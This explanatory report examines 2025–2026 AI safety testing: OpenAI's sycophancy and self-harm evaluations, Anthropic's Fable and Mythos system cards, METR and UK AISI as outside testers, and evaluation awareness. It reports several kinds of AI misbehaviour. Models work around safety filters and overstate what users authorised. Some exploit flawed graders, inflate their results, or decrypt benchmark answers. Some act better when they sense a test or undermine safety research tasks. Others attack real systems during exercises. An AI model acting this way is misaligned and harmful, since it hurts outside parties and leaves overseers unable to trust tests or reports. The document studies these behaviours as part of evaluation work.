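Emotional reliance also went from a research topic to a test. By October 2025, OpenAI had consulted more than 170 mental health experts and introduced a set of test prompts for it in an *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*. By 2026 the company was also testing for it in long simulated conversations, in which a model playing a difficult user reacts to each answer. The two system cards OpenAI published for GPT-5.6 that summer have no section on sycophancy itself, so outsiders can't track the 2025 sycophancy score across models.

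OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) also uses a method that starts from real conversations. OpenAI takes past chats, has the new model rewrite the last answer, and counts how many of the new answers are bad. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues developed the method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* because ordinary tests cover too little, don't resemble normal use and are easy for models to recognise. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the method correctly predicted whether a problem would become more or less common 92% of the time.

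A test that replays past conversations and replaces a single answer in each would include the personal conversations in which the April model did harm. But someone has to tell the grader to look for flattery, and replacing a single answer can't show how weeks of agreement affect a person.

For the August update, the new tests and a trial with real users gave different results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for that update, reports that the new model broke the rules on self-harm in 9.9% of its messages in the simulated conversations, up from 3.3% for the model it replaced. The conversations are deliberately difficult, so these aren't rates for normal use. OpenAI saw no increase in the user trial, launched the model and promised to keep monitoring it. This decision was better founded than the one in 2025 because the trial counted bad answers as well as approval. But such answers are rare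 in ordinary traffic, and the card doesn't give the size of the trial, so readers can't tell how large an increase it could have missed.

### Overruled, or too vague to act on?

On one reading of the April 2025 events, hands-on testing worked and management overruled it. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* takes roughly this view, saying that OpenAI released the update despite recognised problems. OpenAI's account partly supports this view. Testers noticed something that the metrics did not show, and the company says it should have paid closer attention.

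One can also argue that "slightly off" is too weak a warning to stop a release. How useful the warning is depends on how often testers say the same about updates that turn out fine, which OpenAI hasn't published. Suppose 10% of updates are bad, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of the bad ones and 40% of the good ones. An update that makes testers uneasy then has only an 18% chance of being bad, and a company that stopped every such update would hold back 44% of all its updates. If testers were uneasy about only 5% of good updates, that 18% chance would be 64%.

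Both readings, like OpenAI's own account, treat the choice as launching or not launching. OpenAI could also have delayed the update for a few days and asked the testers what felt wrong. The testers might have written 50 prompts containing weak poems, bad plans and mistaken beliefs, and compared the old model's answers with the new one's. If flattery had risen from 15% of answers to 50%, even a test that small would almost always have detected the increase.

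OpenAI would not have had to invent a test for sycophancy, since Ren and colleagues had compared 26 chat models on a sycophancy benchmark in 2024. The testers' unease was weak grounds for cancelling the update, but it was a good reason to run a test like that before launch. OpenAI's decision to launch without one is harder to defend than its doubts about the testers' hunch.

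## Claude Fable 5.1: both kinds of test in a 2026 release

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, with a system card of more than 200 pages. About 40 of those pages cover capability benchmarks, and most of the rest cover tests for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour. Anthropic released version 5.2 of both models on 9 November.

### One model, two sets of safeguards

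Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same trained model, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Fable is available to everyone and has extra filters that block risky tasks in biology and computer security. Mythos has looser filters, and only vetted people and organisations can use it directly.

Anthropic ran its standard sets of harmful and harmless requests on Mythos 5.1, which rarely refused the harmless ones. But most people use Fable, and Anthropic acknowledges that Fable's filters will keep blocking some harmless requests as a precaution. Mythos's low over-refusal rate therefore doesn't show how often they will do so.

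Fable's filters have had this problem since the first version. In its June launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic estimated that the filters would trigger in under 5% of sessions, sometimes on harmless requests. A weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, would then answer instead. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false alarms. Anthropic kept blocking subjects such as virology and toxicology, where the same knowledge can be used for medicine or weapons.

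### What each kind of test found

| Kind of test | What it covered | Result for the 5.1 models |
|---|---|---|
| Capability benchmarks | Coding, science, computer use, professional work | Better than Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on most |
| Fixed safety sets | Single harmful requests | Bad answers somewhat more often than from recent Claude models |
| Over-refusal tests | Harmless requests on sensitive subjects | Rarely refused |
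| Multi-turn tests | Harmful requests spread over a conversation | About as good as Mythos 5 |
| Automated probing | An audit for many kinds of misbehaviour | Slightly worse than Claude Opus 5, better than Mythos 5 |
| Expert red-teaming | Attempts to get past Fable's security filters | No evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity |
| Outside testers | Ability to do AI research | In line with Anthropic's own rating of low risk |

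The card's executive summary gives most of these results as comparisons with earlier models. One of the few rates comes from monitoring inside Anthropic. In fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, or under 100 in a million, Mythos 5.1 worked around a safety filter or a faulty permission check, always to finish the user's task and occasionally by overstating what the user had authorised.

Anthropic tested whether Claude Fable 5.2 could repair software, do legal work or operate a computer. The capability benchmarks did not include MT-Bench or the Arena. On agentic coding tasks, Fable 5.2 matched or beat Fable 5 at about half the cost.

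So the same update brought better scores on most capability tests and worse answers to single harmful requests. Anthropic's next model had similarly mixed results. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from 22 September, reports that the model equalled or beat the 5.1 models on many tests. As an agent, it helped with legitimate and borderline security tasks at the highest rate of any model in the comparison, but refused malicious requests at the lowest rate. In long conversations, it handled the topic of biological weapons better than Opus 5 did, but handled surveillance and influence operations worse.

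### Which results counted towards the release

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for catastrophic risks, sets thresholds for dangerous abilities. Higher scores on tests of these abilities indicate greater risk. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model couldn't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic therefore released Fable 5.1 with the same biology filters as Fable 5. In computer security, where the 5.1 models were the strongest it had released, Anthropic set the filters to block more than strictly necessary.

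A version of the model without safety training ran a simulated political influence campaign and scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result "inconclusive" because the test had become too easy and used simulated people as targets. That is a fair reading, since failing an easy test suggests that a model lacks the ability, but passing doesn't show that it has it. However, this leaves Anthropic without a good measurement of a harm that it considers serious enough for a threshold.

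Anthropic released the model despite its worse answers to single harmful requests. The company reports that the model did better with the standing safety instructions used on claude.ai, its chat site. Businesses that build their own products on the model don't get those instructions automatically.

OpenAI made a similar choice when it launched its August update to GPT-5.6 despite worse results on self-harm in simulated conversations. OpenAI expected the product to do better based on a trial with real users, while Anthropic relied on repeating its tests with extra instructions.

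A trial with the later Mythos 5.2 shows how much judgment the thresholds require. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's review of that model's system card, quotes the results. Participants had 16 hours to write a report with the model's help on one of two research problems, about viruses that infect bacteria or about rare-earth metals. Graders estimated that the reports would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 in the trial with Opus 5.5. Of the 16 people on each problem, 13 and 14 respectively said they couldn't have finished in time without it. But no report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were.

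Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 still couldn't replace rare experts. Mowshowitz agrees, but objects that nobody outside the company knows what score would have changed the decision. Kaur's proposal that developers commit to pass marks before testing would meet this objection. The participants' statements are also weak evidence, because people are poor judges of what they could have done without a tool they have just used.

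### Who the outside testers are

Anthropic ran most of the tests for the 5.1 models itself. It also gave outside evaluators versions of the model with and without harmlessness training, and it considers their findings when deciding whether to launch. This outside testing is part of Anthropic's framework for complying with California's law on advanced AI and the EU's code of practice.

METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI systems handle long, difficult tasks, has published the terms of its work with Anthropic. For the 5.1 models, METR (2026) had ten business days of access, including to the model's visible reasoning. It ran a few tests of its own, such as an open-ended research task and a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget. But it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, so the two based their conclusions on largely the same evidence. Anthropic supplied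 scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and made a staff member available for an interview.

Anthropic didn't pay METR for this work, so METR avoided one conflict of interest faced by testers such as Gray Swan, whose clients include the developers. But Anthropic still controls access, and it could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

Anthropic wrote that outside testing of Opus 5.5 was consistent with its finding that the model was far from replacing its researchers. However, METR (2026) states in its summary of that evaluation that it wasn't trying to verify whether Anthropic had complied with any particular threshold, or to assess whether the model was aligned.

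Another limit is that METR (2026) recorded its observations on Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, nearly seven weeks before the release. It used a version that it elsewhere calls "Model 3 Early", and found the model substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable answers, but probably unable to fully automate AI research.

METR had much deeper access for a separate project, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), in which it examined confidential data on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions, but readers can't check how it got from the evidence to the conclusions.

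According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated that AI was making Anthropic's research about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to three times. Anthropic had written in the Opus 5.5 card that its own measures showed no sustained doubling due to AI. The two positions are compatible, but METR's range includes values both below and above a doubling. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic should have treated Mythos 5.2 as crossing its threshold for automated research.

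METR's reviewers have also disagreed with Anthropic in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low but said they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. These are signs of good faith, but an evaluator who depends on a company's permission may still hesitate to test the limits of that good faith.

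In late September NPR reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators. The story, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026), raised doubts about both the evaluators' independence and the state of the science. More independence wouldn't solve the second problem, since independent evaluators still need tests that work.

### The dispute at OpenAI

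Outside evaluators also depend on what a developer's staff are willing to tell them. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press gives both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). OpenAI says its investigation found that the three had broken its rules on sensitive information, and that the firings were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out.

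The researchers reject this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

Outsiders can't tell from these accounts whether the researchers broke the rules. A company is entitled to protect secrets, and an evaluator's access usually comes with limits. But even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, careful employees will tell evaluators less when they don't know exactly what they may share. Written rules for staff would reduce this risk.

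### Governments as testers

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests models before and after release. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, highlights an unflattering UK AISI result that Anthropic published in the card. UK AISI found Mythos 5 about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks, meaning that the model worked against attempts to test its own behaviour. The ratio alone doesn't show how common this was, since seven times a very small rate may still be small.

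Anthropic didn't submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AISI before its release. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. The Mythos 5.2 card again has a section on UK AISI testing.

The US arrangement is voluntary too. An executive order of 2 June called for a framework for testing whether advanced American models can carry out cyberattacks, and the White House completed the framework by early August. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the tests are meant to take place before a model's wider release, and that the government invites developers to take part but can't compel them.

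Voluntary testing can find serious problems when developers cooperate. But a developer can skip the test for the model most likely to do badly, or for one it wants to release quickly. The US framework also covers only hacking, so a model could do well under it and still flatter users or mishandle a mental health crisis.

### Models that recognise a test

Both benchmarks and red-teaming rely on a model behaving in a test as it would in use. Anthropic now regularly measures how often its models recognise tests. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, reports that Mythos Preview, an earlier model, privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main behaviour tests. The rate was higher in the scenarios most relevant to loss of control, such as those about resisting shutdown.

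For later models, Anthropic has used a stricter measure. An investigator examines signals inside the model, and a judge scores from 1 to 10 how strongly they show that the model treated the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more means that this belief was connected to a specific choice the model made. The shares of audit transcripts at that level, as cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes them, are:

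| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or more (%) |
|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 32 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35 |
| Opus 5.5 | 36 |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43 |

The post's main complaint is that Anthropic reports how often Mythos 5.2 recognised a test but not whether it then behaved better or worse, or by how much. Readers therefore can't correct the safety results for this effect.

A simple calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose a model recognises a share a of the tests and never misbehaves in those, but behaves normally in the rest. Then

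real rate of misbehaviour = measured rate / (1 − a)

If the model recognised 43% of the tests (a = 0.43), a measured rate of 2% would mean a real rate of 3.5%. But if it recognised 90% of the tests about shutdown, the real rate on those tests would be ten times the measured one. A separate figure for each kind of scenario is therefore more useful than an average over all of them.

A small experiment suggests the effect can be large. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested models on a task designed to tempt them into cheating, with and without an opening line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The line reduced Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of attempts to 7%. Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%.

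On a wider set of such tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, against about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next best model. But when the author tried an ordinary coding task with a flawed grader, Fable 5.2 exploited the flaw, and it seemed to overstate its results about as much as Opus 5.5 did. Some of the difference in cheating rates may therefore come from Fable 5.2 recognising the traps rather than being more honest. The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

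A model that recognizes a test can look better behaved than it is, and it can also score higher on capability benchmarks than its abilities warrant. BrowseComp, for example, measures how well models find obscure information on the web. *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (Anthropic, 2026) describes cases in which the model worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the stored answers. Getting answers this way takes considerable skill, but not the skill that BrowseComp is supposed to measure.

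More realistic tests would help. OpenAI's method of replaying real conversations is one attempt, but this is harder with agents, whose actions have consequences.

### Tests that reached real people

In July 2026, UK AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that required it to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, as was standard in the institute's hacking tests at the time, and ran without the security filters that Anthropic puts on its public models. In nine of 43 runs, it took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

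In one of these, it attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in a simulation to find out why. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated too. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers showed similar problems.

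The model treated a real situation as a test, whereas the usual worry is that a model will recognise a real test. This also weakens a common excuse for bad behaviour in simulations, that the model knew nobody could get hurt. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators count such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

Models can also get internet access by accident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during exercises built by an outside partner. The models had been told that they had no internet connection, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet.

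Anthropic found three of these cases in July by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth, from January, after noticing overlooked transcripts while preparing material for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for closer review by Claude, and Anthropic found no other cases as serious. The 481 million figure can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because the search deliberately included a great many transcripts in which the model may never have had internet access.

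In the card for the 5.1 models, Anthropic raised its rating for the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing the uncertainty these incidents had created.

On 9 October Anthropic reported more cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on live websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. Usually the model had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. In one July case, covered by *Fortune*, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The tip ended up in spam, but the police called the two months Anthropic took to detect and report it "unacceptable".

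Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal and suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations. UK AISI has also stopped enabling internet access by default in its hacking tests. Both decisions protect outsiders but make realistic testing harder, because a model that can't reach the internet has one more clue that it is in a test. Testers can instead build copies of websites, as Gray Swan did for its 2026 contest, but the copies have to be convincing and someone has to check that they are cut off from the internet.
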